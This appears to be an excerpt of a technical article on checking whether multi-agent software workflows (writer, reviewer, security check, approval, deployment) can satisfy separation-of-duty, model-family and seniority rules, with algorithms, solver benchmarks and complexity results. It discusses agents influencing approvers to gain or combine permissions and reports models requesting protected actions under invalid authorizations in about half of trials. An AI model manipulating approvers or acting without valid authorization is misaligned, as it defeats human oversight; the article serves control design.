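R4 probably catches some extra mistakes, but the reviewer's accuracy looks more important. A team could require every reviewer to reach a minimum score on changes with known defects. This requirement would be an authorization for s2, because it concerns only one step.

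### Influence between agents, and what separate credentials still provide

Two agents can have different models and credentials and still not be independent, because one may influence the other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* points out that agents can approve and amplify one another's permissions in ways that reviewing each permission separately misses. It proposes drawing a graph of the agents, with an arrow from one to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The graph keeps only arrows whose potential reach across the organization exceeds a threshold the security team chooses.

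The test then checks each pair in which one agent can approve access for the other. If the requester can influence the approver, it might manipulate the decision. If the approver can influence the requester, the two might combine the power to grant access with the power to use it. The pair fails in either case, even if the influence passes through other agents.

The test is cautious by design, and the only demonstration is a constructed example, so there is no evidence of how often such influence causes harm. The test can't require complete isolation, since a reviewer has to read what the writer wrote. In the software example, checking for influence beyond the change itself would be more useful. For example, if a1 can edit b1's review instructions, R1 and R4 both hold, but the review isn't worth much.

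Still, separate credentials are worth having even for two copies of the same model. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused questions: who can send messages to whom, whose signatures authorize an action, and who can ask a tool to carry it out. An agent can pass on an approval without having the right to give one. The *authority cut* is the smallest number of principals (independent credential holders) whose signatures would authorize an action. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires signatures from any two of three principals.

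In tests with invalid authorizations, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The tool checked the signatures itself and carried out none of these requests. This was expected because the check was deterministic, but it shows why a signature rule is valuable even when the agents' judgment is poor. The rule also helps if a key is stolen, because somebody who steals a1's key can't also sign as a2.

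However, the guarantee assumes that nobody shares credentials and that honest principals don't sign unsupported false claims. The second assumption is doubtful for two copies of one model, because one misleading document might persuade both to sign, whereas forging both signatures would take two keys. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't make a claim true, and a false claim with valid signatures from compromised principals could pass their check.

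Separate contexts also help somewhat, because a second copy that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning can look at the change afresh. Two reviews by the same model overlap by only about half. R1 therefore protects reasonably well against stolen keys and random lapses when it counts credentials, but only weakly against a mistake that both copies are prone to make.

### The types of constraint

Once a team has chosen its counts, most rules fit one of a few types. Some types are *user-independent*, which means they depend only on which steps share a principal, not on who that principal is. A constraint is user-independent if any assignment that satisfies it still does so after the principals are swapped for others, as long as no two principals are replaced by the same one. This property determines which algorithms can check the workflow. It applies only to constraints, so the authorization lists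 can be as specific as the team likes.

Separation of duty and binding of duty are both user-independent. A useful binding for agents might require whoever deploys a change to also undo the deployment if it fails. This adds an undo step, s6, and the constraint s5 = s6. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (Crampton, Crowston and colleagues, 2012) handles a binding by merging the two steps into one, which only principals authorized for both may perform. Only agents may deploy, so if the company lets only people undo deployments, no principal can perform the merged step, and the workflow is impossible even without a separation rule.

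Treating more agents as the same makes separation rules harder to satisfy and binding rules easier. For example, if a binding rule identifies agents by credential, only a1 may undo a1's deployment, but if it identifies them by model family, a2 may do it too. A team that redefines "different" across all its rules at once could therefore tighten some and loosen others by accident.

A counting constraint sets how many principals may or must take part in a group of steps. *Algorithms for the workflow satisfiability problem engineered for counting constraints* (Cohen, Crampton and colleagues, 2018) covers rules that require at least, at most or exactly r principals, where r is usually below five. For agents, a rule might allow at most two deployments to handle the steps that expose customer data, or require at least four principals across the five steps of a software change.

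Counting constraints need careful wording. If a change gets three reviews and the policy requires "at least two reviewers", one agent may do two of the reviews. To make every reviewer different, the policy must require at least three. A counting constraint is user-independent unless it names a particular agent, as "a1 must perform at least two steps" does. Cohen and colleagues note that all the constraints in the US standard for role-based access control are user-independent, which helps explain why research has concentrated on constraints of this kind.

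Seniority constraints require one principal to outrank another, as when the approver of a purchase order must be more senior than its creator. They aren't user-independent, because swapping the two people breaks the rule. Permissions alone can't easily replace them. If a company lets a junior role create orders and a senior role approve them, anyone in the senior role normally inherits the junior permissions and could create and approve the same order.

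Crampton and colleagues use an expenses workflow with two preparation steps and two approvals to show how much difference a seniority rule can make. Alice is senior to Bob and Carol, and all three may perform every step. Each approver must outrank the matching preparer, so Alice has to give both approvals, but the task is impossible because another rule requires different people to approve the claim and the payment. If each approver only has to be a different person from the matching preparer, three people are enough to complete the task.

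With agents, a team also has to define who outranks whom. The same paper suggests that one principal could count as senior to another if it may perform every step the other may perform and at least one more. In the software example, h1 may perform s3 and s4, and h2 only s4, but every agent may perform steps that neither person may. Under that definition, no person would be senior to any agent, so a rule that the approver must outrank the writer would stop all work. The team would need an explicit ranking that puts people above agents.

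R4 needs another type of constraint because it concerns groups of principals. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2018) covers principals who belong to classes such as departments, with rules like "different people from the same department". A constraint is *class-independent* if it depends only on which steps go to the same class, not on which class that is or who in it does the work. For R4, the classes are model families, and each person can form a class of one.

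R4 isn't user-independent. It holds if a1 writes and b1 reviews, but replacing b1 with a2 breaks it, even though a1 and a2 are different principals. User-independent constraints are the special case in which every principal forms its own class. In the table, ≁ means "belongs to a different model family from".

| Layer | Constraints | Type | User-independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | s2 ≠ s1 | Separation of duty | Yes |
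| R2 | s3 ≠ s1, s3 ≠ s2 | Separation of duty | Yes |
| R3 | s4 ≠ s3, s5 ≠ s1 | Separation of duty | Yes |
| R4 | s2 ≁ s1 | Class-independent | No |
| R5, model family | s5 ≁ s1 | Class-independent | No |
| R5, reviewer and deployer | s5 ≠ s2 | Separation of duty | Yes |

Crampton and colleagues' method can also handle several groupings at once, provided they nest, as departments do within a university's faculties. Deployments nest within models, and models within developers, so a team can safely use rules that count separations at different levels. Groups based on accountable humans may not nest with model families. For example, if h1 is accountable for a1 and b1 while h2 is accountable for a2, the groups cut across the families. A team that counts some separations by model family and others by accountable human may then have rules that the method doesn't cover.

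## Checking whether any valid plan exists

Once a team has written its rules as authorizations and constraints, a program can decide whether any valid plan exists. A short script that tries every plan is enough for a workflow as small as the software example. Larger workflows need a better method, and most of the good ones decide which steps will share a principal before deciding who the principals are.

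### Trying every plan

With n principals and k steps, there are n^k possible plans, because each step has n options. The brute-force method checks these plans one by one against all the rules and stops at the first valid one. If no plan is valid, the workflow is unsatisfiable.

The software example has five principals and five steps, so there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible plans. A script that picks each step's principal from that step's authorization list has to check only 72 of them. It would almost instantly find four valid plans under R1 to R4 and none under R1 to R5.

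Brute force quickly becomes impractical. With 100 principals and 10 steps, there are 100^10 = 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. Authorization lists reduce the number, but if ten principals may perform each step, 10^10 plans remain, and every additional step multiplies that by ten.

Most of the work in a brute-force search is repetition. Suppose any of twenty engineers may write or review a change, and the only constraint is that the writer and reviewer differ. All 380 plans with two different engineers satisfy the constraint for the same reason, but a search that lists every valid plan checks each one separately.

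### Grouping the steps first

Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2013), in *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, removed this repetition for user-independent constraints, which depend only on which steps share a principal. Their method works with patterns, which are groupings of the steps where each group goes to a different principal. Three steps, for example, have five patterns: all together, all separate, or any one step alone with the other two together.

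The number of ways to group k steps, called the kth Bell number, is 52 for five steps and 115,975 for ten, however many principals there are. With 100 principals and ten steps, a program therefore has to consider 115,975 groupings instead of 10^20 plans. It discards any grouping that breaks a constraint. For the rest, it tests whether each group can be assigned to a different principal who is authorized for every step in it.

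R1 to R3 are user-independent, so they can serve as an example. Together they require that s1, s2 and s3 all go to different principals, that s4 is separate from s3, and that s5 is separate from s1. Ten of the 52 groupings satisfy these constraints. Seven of the ten put the approval in the same group as writing, reviewing or deploying. Only people may approve and only agents may do the other three jobs, so no principal can take such a group, which leaves three groupings.

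The program tests a grouping of steps using *bipartite matching*. It links each group to every principal who may perform all of the group's steps. A matching is a set of these links in which no group or principal appears twice. The groups can go to different authorized principals exactly when some matching covers every group.

Suppose all five steps are in separate groups and the program fills them in order, so a1 writes, a2 reviews, b1 runs the security check and h1 approves. Nobody is left to deploy, because a1, a2 and b1 already have other steps. The matching algorithm then looks for a chain of reassignments that frees somebody. b1 can move to deployment, h1 can take over the security check and h2 can approve. That covers all five steps and gives a valid plan under R1 to R3. If no such chain exists, no matching can cover more groups than the current one, so the algorithm never has to try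 every combination.

By Hall's marriage theorem, a matching fails only when some set of groups has fewer authorized principals between them than there are groups in the set. Crampton's 2005 algorithm compared only two steps at a time, so it could miss such a shortage.

The method is correct for two reasons:

- It is enough to test the constraints once per grouping. If two plans have the same grouping, swapping principals turns one plan into the other without merging any two principals, and a swap like that can't affect a user-independent constraint. Both plans therefore satisfy the constraint or both break it.
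- No plan is missed, because every plan has exactly one grouping. Authorizations do depend on who the principals are, but the matching takes care of those.

A workflow with k steps has at most k^k groupings, because every grouping can be produced by labelling each step with a number from 1 to k and putting steps with the same label in one group. This bound equals 2^(k log k), with logarithms to base 2. Testing each grouping takes polynomial time, so the method runs in O*(2^(k log k)) time, where the star means that polynomial factors are left out. This is an upper bound for this method and doesn't rule out a faster one. It is also loose, since for ten steps it allows 10^10 groupings when there are only 115,975.

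### Building groupings one step at a time

A program can rule out some groupings without writing them out in full. *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints* describes a backtracking search that adds one step at a time, either to an existing group or to a new one. If a partial grouping breaks a constraint, or the matching fails, the program abandons it and every grouping that would extend it.

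In the software example, s1, s2 and s3 must start three separate groups. The constraints allow s4 to join s1, join s2 or start a new group, but nobody could take either of the combined groups. That leaves one partial grouping, with s4 in its own group, and the program only has to place s5.

The search works best when it starts with the most constrained steps. In tests with 40 steps, choosing the order well cut the search from about 57 billion partial groupings to about a million. The program also needs to store only one partial grouping at a time. Earlier versions of the method stored huge numbers, which limited those versions to about 20 steps.

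Adding principals makes little difference to the search. If there are k steps, there are at most k groups, so a group with k authorized principals will always have one that no other group is using. The matching can ignore any authorized principals beyond the first k for each group.

### A faster method for regular constraints

For some constraints, a program can check each group of steps separately instead of the whole grouping. In their 2013 paper, Crampton and colleagues call a set of steps ineligible if giving exactly those steps to one principal would always break a constraint, and eligible otherwise. A constraint is *regular* if every plan made up entirely of eligible sets satisfies it.

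Separation of duty is regular. For R1, a set of steps is ineligible if it contains both s1 and s2, and any plan in which no group contains both satisfies the rule. Limits on how many steps one principal may perform are also regular. A rule that five steps need at least three principals is not regular, because a group of three steps can be part of a permitted plan, and so can a group of two, but a plan with one group of three and one group of two has only two principals.

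The method builds a table with a row for each principal and a column for each of the 2^k subsets of the k steps. An entry is 1 if the set is eligible and the principal is authorized for every step in it, and 0 otherwise. Under R1 to R3, b1's row has a 1 for {s2}, {s3}, {s5}, {s2, s5} and {s3, s5}. It also has a 1 for the empty set, since b1 may do nothing. The workflow is satisfiable if the steps can be divided among the principals so that each principal's entry for its assigned set is 1.

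This is a case of Max Weighted Partition, which can be solved without going through every division. With k steps and c constraints, the check takes time proportional to 2^k(c + n²), ignoring smaller factors, or O*(2^k) for short. For ten steps, 2^k is 1,024.

The algorithm may not save time in practice. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, point out that it relies on inclusion–exclusion, a counting technique that makes easy cases take nearly as long as hard ones. A backtracking search, by contrast, can stop as soon as it finds a valid plan.

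Rewriting a team's other rules as regular ones can make them stricter. Crampton and colleagues note that a rule requiring at least t principals for q steps will always hold if nobody performs more than (q − 1)/(t − 1) of those steps. If five steps need at least four principals, this limit is 4/3, so each principal may perform only one step and the workflow now needs five principals. In the software example, the rewritten rule would exclude the plan in which b1 both reviews and deploys. If a2 were out of service, only that kind of plan would be left, so the rewritten rule would make the task impossible.

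### Adding model families

R4 requires the writer and reviewer to come from different model families, so knowing which steps share a principal isn't enough to check it. For class-independent constraints like this one, Crampton and colleagues add a second level of grouping, for steps that go to the same class of principals. Here the classes are model A, model B, h1 and h2.

The program first chooses a grouping by principal, as before. It then combines some of those groups into larger ones, each to be assigned to a single class, and checks the class constraints. Finally, it does the matching at two levels, first testing whether each class has enough authorized principals to take the smaller groups, then assigning the larger groups to different classes.

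In the earlier grouping, all five steps are separate. One way to combine the groups is to give s1 and s5 to the same class and each of the other steps to its own class. This satisfies R4 because s1 and s2 go to different classes. The table shows which classes could take each larger group.

| Steps | Classes that could take them |
| --- | --- |
| s1 and s5 | Model A |
| s2 | Model A, model B |
| s3 | Model B, h1 |
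| s4 | h1, h2 |

Only model A can take s1 and s5. It has two deployments, a1 and a2, so a1 can write and a2 can deploy. Model A then can't take s2, so b1 must. That leaves h1 for the security check and h2 for the approval, which completes one of the four valid plans under R1 to R4.

R5, which separates the reviewer from the deployer, rules this plan out. With R5 added, seven groupings by principal still satisfy the separation rules. Five of them contain a group that nobody is authorized to take. In the other two, b1 would have to take two groups. With no groupings left to try, the program reports that the workflow is unsatisfiable.

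The second level makes the search longer. Ten steps can be grouped in about 16.7 million ways with two levels, compared with 115,975 with one level, and the bound on running time rises to O*(2^(k log 3k)). Crampton and colleagues tested the method on 210 random workflows with 20 to 30 steps and ten principals per step. It solved all of them, taking 5.2 seconds on average for those with 30 steps. SAT4J, a general-purpose solver, failed on almost 40% of the workflows, usually because it ran out of memory.

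In the software example, R4 leaves b1 as the only possible reviewer, so the team could remove a1 and a2 from the authorization list for s2 and use the ordinary method without a second level.

Karapetyan and Gutin generalize this shortcut. If the writer could come from either of two model families, the program could run the check once for each family, with the reviewer coming from outside the writer's family. If either run finds a valid plan, the workflow is satisfiable. Five rules that each split into two cases would multiply the work by at most 2^5 = 32. The approach also covers classes that cut across one another, such as model families and accountable humans, which the two-level method can't handle.

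### Using a general-purpose solver

Most teams won't want to write these algorithms themselves, but they can encode the workflow for an existing solver. A SAT solver works with true-or-false variables and logical conditions. A pseudo-Boolean solver also accepts sums and inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Constraint solvers and integer-programming solvers allow variables with more than two values.

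The most obvious description uses a variable x(s, u) for each step s and principal u, equal to 1 if u performs s and 0 otherwise. The variables for each step must add up to 1, and x(s, u) must be 0 if u isn't authorized for s. R1 becomes x(s1, u) + x(s2, u) ≤ 1 for every principal u, so this one rule needs 100 inequalities when there are 100 principals.

A better description adds a variable m(s, t) for each pair of steps, which is 1 if the same principal performs both. R1 becomes simply m(s1, s2) = 0, and a binding of duty sets the variable to 1. If at most two principals may perform three steps, at least one of the three pairs must share a principal, so their m variables must add up to at least 1. Two further conditions connect the variables:

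- If m(s, t) = 1, then x(s, u) = x(t, u) for every principal u. If m(s, t) = 0, no principal has both x(s, u) = 1 and x(t, u) = 1.
- If s and t share a principal, and t and v share a principal, then so do s and v.

The second condition follows from the first, but stating it separately usually speeds up the search. R4 still needs the x variables to prohibit each pairing of a writer and a reviewer from the same family, for example with x(s1, a1) + x(s2, a2) ≤ 1.

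The pair variables let the solver group the steps before it assigns principals, much as the specialized algorithms do. A third option uses one variable per step, whose value is the principal who performs that step. R1 is then y(s1) ≠ y(s2). This version is the easiest to read, but it doesn't work with a SAT or pseudo-Boolean solver.

A team can also use the pair variables to find out whether two steps must go to different principals, by adding a rule that the steps share one and checking whether the workflow becomes unsatisfiable. Under R1 to R4, nine of the ten pairs in the software example must be separate, although the rules explicitly separate only five. Only the reviewer and the deployer can be either the same principal or different ones, and R5 rules out both options.

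The solver can also find the smallest number of principals a workflow needs, which is useful when nobody has decided who will do the work. The team assumes there are k principals, each authorized for everything, and limits how many may take part. Binary search then finds the minimum in about four checks for a ten-step workflow. The minimum under R1 to R3 is three.

When the solver finds a valid plan, a person can easily check it against the original rules. A report that no plan exists is harder to check by eye, and a mistyped rule can make a workable workflow look impossible, so it's worth first testing the program on a few small workflows whose answers are known.

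### What the experiments found

In *Pattern-Based Approach to the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with User-Independent Constraints*, Karapetyan and three co-authors compared their backtracking algorithm with older methods and two general-purpose solvers. In the main tests, they generated 100 random workflows of each size, with ten principals per step. They adjusted the number of separation rules so that about half the workflows were satisfiable, because these borderline cases are the hardest. With few rules, there are many valid plans to find, and with many rules, the search hits contradictions early.

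The backtracking algorithm raised the practical limit from about 20 steps to about 50. With 18 steps, it could handle more than 100 million principals in under a second. SAT4J ran several orders of magnitude faster with pair variables than with x variables alone, but it was still 10 to 100 times slower than the backtracking algorithm. So was OR-Tools, Google's constraint solver, which used one variable per step.

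The same team also tried three real workflows, for trip requests, IT financial reporting and quality-management budgeting, with five, seven and nine steps. The algorithm solved a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable version of each in under a millisecond. So the random tests are probably much harder than most organizations need. But the researchers argue that real workflows may often be borderline too, because organizations tend to add rules until work gets stuck, then relax them until it can continue.

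In 2021, Karapetyan and Gutin tested only general-purpose solvers and added Z3, which combines logic with other kinds of reasoning such as arithmetic. The table shows the largest number of steps for which the median time stayed under 60 seconds, again with 100 random workflows of each size and ten principals per step.

| Description of the problem | SAT4J | OR-Tools | Z3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
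| x variables only | 16 | 19 | 10 |
| x variables and pair variables | 47 | 50 | 43 |
| One variable per step | Not possible | 41 | 34 |

How the problem is described matters more than which solver is used. Even the slowest solver reached 43 steps with pair variables, while the fastest reached only 19 without them. These results come from a single thread on a server chip from about 2013, so current hardware should do somewhat better.

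The study also included constraints that aren't user-independent, such as a rule that the same department must perform two particular steps. OR-Tools with pair variables took about as long on these as on ordinary constraints. With 18 steps, its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of principals.

The earlier paper favored the specialized algorithm because it was much faster. The 2021 paper instead recommends a general-purpose solver with pair variables, which is easier to build and maintain and can handle almost any realistic constraint. It didn't retest the specialized algorithm, so it provides no evidence that the speed advantage has disappeared. But the difference between a hundredth of a second and a full second hardly matters for a design check that a team runs whenever a rule changes.

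### Choosing a method

A team can start by multiplying the lengths of its authorization lists to get the number of plans a brute-force search would have to check.

| Workflow | Method |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about a million authorized plans, with any constraints | Try every plan |
| Up to about 12 steps, with user-independent constraints only | Go through the groupings and use matching |
| Up to about 50 steps, with any mix of constraints | Use a solver with pair variables |
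| Too slow for a solver, with user-independent constraints only | Use the backtracking algorithm |
| Too slow for a solver, with classes that nest | Use the two-level algorithm |

These limits are approximate. Twelve steps have about 4.2 million groupings, which a simple program can handle, but fifteen have about 1.4 billion. The figure of 50 steps comes from deliberately difficult workflows, so a larger workflow with fewer rules may still be easy to check. The O*(2^k) method isn't in the table because its advantage is mainly theoretical.

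A team that expects its set of rules to grow could reasonably start with a solver, so that it doesn't have to switch methods when someone adds the first rule about model families.

### What a valid plan doesn't guarantee

The check treats every principal on the authorization lists as available. All four valid plans under R1 to R4 need b1 to review, h1 to run the security check and h2 to approve. If any of them is unavailable, the workflow is impossible to complete, even though the check found valid plans.

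The run can also get stuck if people take steps in an unlucky order. Suppose the team allowed the approval to come before the security check. After b1 reviews a change, h1 might approve it. Nobody could then run the security check, because b1 has reviewed the change and h1 has approved it. A valid plan existed at the start, with h2 as the approver, but the software would have had to keep h1 free for the security check.

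A plan can also be valid even if its reviews are poor, because the check considers only who performs each step. A reviewer that approves everything satisfies R1 and R4 as well as a careful one does.

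## What the complexity results guarantee

The running time of every checking method described so far can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a workflow. Complexity theory helps explain how much of that growth is unavoidable. Some of its results are as well supported as before, but the most precise ones relied on two assumptions that were found to be false in October 2026.

### Why separation of duty is enough to make the check hard

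Wang and Li's proof that the WSP is NP-hard needs no rules except separation of duty. It starts from graph coloring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. The puzzle is to color the vertices with a limited number of colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Any such puzzle translates into a workflow:

- Each vertex becomes a step.
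- Each edge becomes a separation of duty between the two steps it joins.
- Each color becomes a principal who is authorized for every step.

A valid plan is then exactly a permitted coloring, so a program that could quickly check every workflow could also quickly color every graph. Graph coloring is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every NP-complete problem and prove that P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. Crampton's 2005 algorithm would have proved that P = NP if it had been correct.

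In the software example, R1 to R3 give a graph with five vertices and five edges. The vertices s1, s2 and s3 are all joined to one another, so the graph needs exactly three colors. R5 adds an edge between s2 and s5, but three colors are still enough because s5 can have the same color as s3. Real workflows are harder because the authorization lists limit which colors each vertex may have. This version of the puzzle is known as list coloring, and Crampton and colleagues point out in their 2012 paper on seniority that it is equivalent to the WSP with only separation rules.

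Checking whether a workflow can be completed is hard even for a team of three principals, because the problem includes coloring a graph with three colors, which is NP-complete. With two principals, ordinary separation rules are easy to check, since choosing who does one step settles every step connected to it. But the problem becomes NP-hard again if rules can require that three steps not all go to the same principal.

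NP-hardness describes the worst case as the number of steps grows. Unless P = NP, no quick rule of thumb, such as comparing the headcount with the number of separation rules, can be right for every workflow. A particular workflow may still be easy to check, and if the number of steps is fixed, even brute force runs in time polynomial in the number of principals.

### Rules that depend on who the principals are

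A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^d, where the exponent d does not depend on k. Here k is the number of steps and n is the number of principals. The grouping method meets this bound for user-independent constraints. Brute force does not, because its running time grows as n^k, which increases by a factor of n with each added step.

Wang and Li proved that the WSP with arbitrary constraints is *W[1]-hard*, which means it isn't FPT unless every problem in W[1], a large class of apparently difficult problems, is FPT too. Their proof starts from a W[1] problem called independent set, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them.

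Suppose a company wants ten AI agents to review a document, with no reviewer able to influence another. In a graph of its agents, with an edge between any two that can influence each other, the company needs an independent set of ten. Any graph could be some company's influence graph, so a method that always handled this rule efficiently would also solve independent set efficiently. If the rule required only ten different agents, the check would be trivial.

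*Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) describes a closely related problem, in which one vertex must be chosen from each of k groups so that the chosen vertices form a clique, meaning that every two are joined. This is essentially a constraint problem with k variables and a rule for every pair. In a workflow, the groups are the authorization lists.

Rules about model families avoid this difficulty because families divide the principals into separate groups. Seniority rules avoid it only if the hierarchy is close enough to a tree. Crampton and colleagues measured this closeness by treewidth, which is 1 if everybody has one manager. It is 3 for the management of Royal Holloway, University of London, where each of three deans reports to all three vice principals. The problem is FPT when the treewidth is bounded, but the guarantee is weak because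 their upper bound on the running time grows as 48^k even when the treewidth is 1.

The hardness proof for arbitrary hierarchies uses a workflow with several working steps and, for every two of them, an approval by somebody who outranks both workers. Each manager outranks exactly two people. A valid plan must therefore choose workers so that every two share a manager, which is the clique problem with groups. That problem is W[1]-hard, so the workflow satisfiability problem (WSP) with arbitrary seniority rules is too.

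The paper reaches this conclusion by a different argument, which has a gap. It proves a limit under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then infers that the limit also holds under the weaker one. This doesn't follow, because results carry over only from a weaker assumption to a stronger one. The construction still supports the conclusion without the stronger assumption.

In their 2013 paper, Crampton and colleagues showed that with simple separation rules, a program can shrink a workflow before checking it, quickly discarding principals until there are no more of them than steps, without changing the answer. They also proved that if the rules involve departments too, no polynomial-time method can always shrink the problem to a comparable size, unless another standard assumption fails. R4 is a rule of this kind, with model families as the departments.

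### The limits that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness alone reveals little about how slow a check has to be. To find out, researchers compared the WSP with 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), from 1999, is the conjecture that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) time. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is the further conjecture that the best possible time approaches 2^n as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows.

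In 2013, Crampton and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a workflow with two principals, one for true and one for false. Each variable becomes two steps, one for the variable and one for its opposite, which different principals must perform. The conditions become rules that three particular steps must not all go to the same principal. For n variables and m conditions, the workflow has 2n + 4m + 2 steps, because the translation needs extra variables. If ETH holds, no algorithm can then check every workflow of this kind in 2^(o(k)) time, where k is the number of steps and o(k) is anything that grows more slowly than k.

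Cohen and colleagues proved a higher limit for user-independent constraints, 2^(o(k log k)). They started with a puzzle on a grid of k rows and k columns, where some pairs of cells conflict and the goal is to choose one cell from each row without choosing two that conflict. They turned each row into a step and each column into a principal. The conflicts then involve particular principals, which a user-independent constraint can't name. So they added a step for each column that only that column's principal may perform, which brings the workflow to 2k steps. A constraint can then refer to a principal as "whoever performs that step".

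For seniority rules, the 2012 paper ruled out algorithms that run in f(k) · n^(o(k/log k)) time, so no algorithm could do much better than brute force. Assuming SETH, Gutin and Wahlström (2015) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* that, for any constant c below 1, no algorithm runs in 2^(ck) time for regular constraints or 2^(ck log k) time for user-independent ones. They concluded that the two main algorithms, which take 2^k and 2^(k log k) time, were "probably optimal".

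In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), both take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time. The exponent grows more slowly than n, and the result holds for conditions of any fixed length, so SETH is false as well. The WSP proofs still correctly show that a faster check would refute ETH or SETH, but since both are false, that is no longer a reason to think a faster check is impossible.

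The new algorithms can check the workflows in the 2013 proof faster, in 2^(o(k)) time. Those workflows have two principals and rules about at most three steps, so their WSP is a 3-SAT problem with one variable per step. The algorithms don't automatically speed up workflows with more principals or rules about more steps.

### What can replace the old assumptions

Researchers have suggested three other assumptions as a basis for limits like these. Brunner and colleagues do not include the WSP in their tables of affected problems, and neither does Molter (2026) in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. The conclusions below come from combining their results with the WSP constructions, so they deserve somewhat less confidence than published theorems.

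Brunner and colleagues favor the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, a 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, for any constant ε above zero. An algorithm with an exponent of L^0.99 would refute it, but one with an exponent of L/log L would not. A limit based on ETH still holds under this hypothesis, in a slightly weaker form, if the translation from 3-SAT doesn't enlarge the problem too much. The 2013 construction meets this condition because its 2n + 4m + 2 steps are roughly proportional to the size of the original problem. If the hypothesis is true, then no algorithm can check every workflow in 2^(k^0.99) time, even with two principals. But the hypothesis is too coarse to separate 2^k from 2^(k log k), so it doesn't rule out a much faster algorithm for user-independent constraints.

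Stefan Szeider's *k×k Clique Hypothesis* closes that gap by assuming that a grid puzzle like the one Cohen and colleagues used can't be solved in 2^(o(k log k)) time. Szeider's puzzle requires an edge between every two chosen cells, while theirs allows none. Swapping the joined and unjoined pairs turns one puzzle into the other, so the hypothesis implies their full limit.

However, this assumption is very close to the conclusion, and Szeider proposed it only on 30 October 2026. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted two other assumptions, including one behind many published limits and another that researchers had only recently proposed.

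The third candidate is FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption behind W[1]-hardness. ETH implies it, but the reverse doesn't follow, so it can still hold even though ETH has been refuted. Molter shows that it also supports many of the old time limits, but only for algorithms where one can compute how large a problem must be before a given saving in the exponent appears.

Two of the limits that Molter lists are useful here:

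- **Satisfiability with conditions of any length.** The assumption rules out 2^(o(n)) time. If every condition also includes one new shared variable, a construction like the one from 2013 needs only 2n + 1 steps. Its rules say that one principal must not perform all the steps in some set, and such rules are regular. So the 2^(o(k)) limit still holds for regular constraints in general.
- **Permutation Hitting.** The task is to choose one cell from each row and column of a grid so that every set on a given list contains a chosen cell. For a grid with D rows, the assumption rules out 2^(o(D log D)) time. Cohen and colleagues' column steps turn this into a workflow with 2D steps and user-independent constraints, so their 2^(o(k log k)) limit survives too.

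For seniority rules, assuming FPT ≠ W[1] shows only that the problem isn't FPT. The k×k Clique Hypothesis gives a stronger bound because it rules out finding a clique of size k in f(k) · n^(o(k)) time. But the seniority construction needs a separate approval step for each pair of working steps, so for a workflow with k steps in total, the hypothesis rules out only f(k) · n^(o(√k)) time.

None of the three assumptions can recover Gutin and Wahlström's exact constants. A hypothesis related to SETH, that satisfiability with conditions of any length takes nearly 2^n time, is still open. With the 2n + 1 steps above, it would rule out 2^(ck) time for regular constraints, but only for c below one half. For user-independent constraints, Gutin and Wahlström's proof lists up to n^r combinations for each condition on r variables, which is practical only if r is fixed. SETH's failure for fixed r therefore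 removes that proof's basis, and neither replacement paper supplies another.

| Constraints | Old limit | What still follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | No 2^(o(k)), from ETH | The same, if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| User-independent | No 2^(o(k log k)), from ETH | The same, if FPT ≠ W[1] or the k×k Clique Hypothesis holds |
| Seniority | No f(k) · n^(o(k/log k)), from ETH | Not FPT, if FPT ≠ W[1]; no f(k) · n^(o(√k)), under the k×k Clique Hypothesis |
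| Regular | No 2^(ck) for c < 1, from SETH | No 2^(ck) for c < 1/2, under the relative of SETH |
| User-independent | No 2^(ck log k) for c < 1, from SETH | No replacement shown |

### Why practice hardly changes

The refutation of ETH doesn't make any existing check slower or less reliable. The algorithms' running times never depended on ETH, which was only a reason to think that nobody would find much better algorithms. Designers will benefit if somebody now finds one.

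The new 3-SAT algorithms are unlikely to help soon. Encoding a 50-step workflow for a solver takes 1,225 pair variables, so 1,000 variables is a realistic size. At n = 1,000, the factor log log n/√log n is about 1.05, with logarithms to base 2. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the formula gives about 2^1,051 operations, which is worse than trying all 2^1,000 choices. The factor doesn't fall below 1 until there are more than 65,536 variables, and it reaches one half only at 2^256 variables. The real constant could be larger or smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee any saving at realistic workflow sizes.

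The number of steps is still the main thing for a designer to watch. Workflows with few steps are easy to check, but splitting one review into three steps can add more checking time than hiring fifty more reviewers. In a large workflow, rules about which steps share a principal, or about nested groups, are also safer than rules about arbitrary pairs of principals. If a solver reaches its time limit, the team should treat the answer as unknown, since a slow check isn't evidence that the workflow is impossible.

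## Finding which rules conflict and repairing them

When a check finds no valid plan, the team knows that its rules conflict but not which ones. The team usually suspects the rule added last. In the software example, the number of valid plans falls as each layer takes effect.

| Rules in force | Valid plans |
| --- | --- |
| Authorizations only | 72 |
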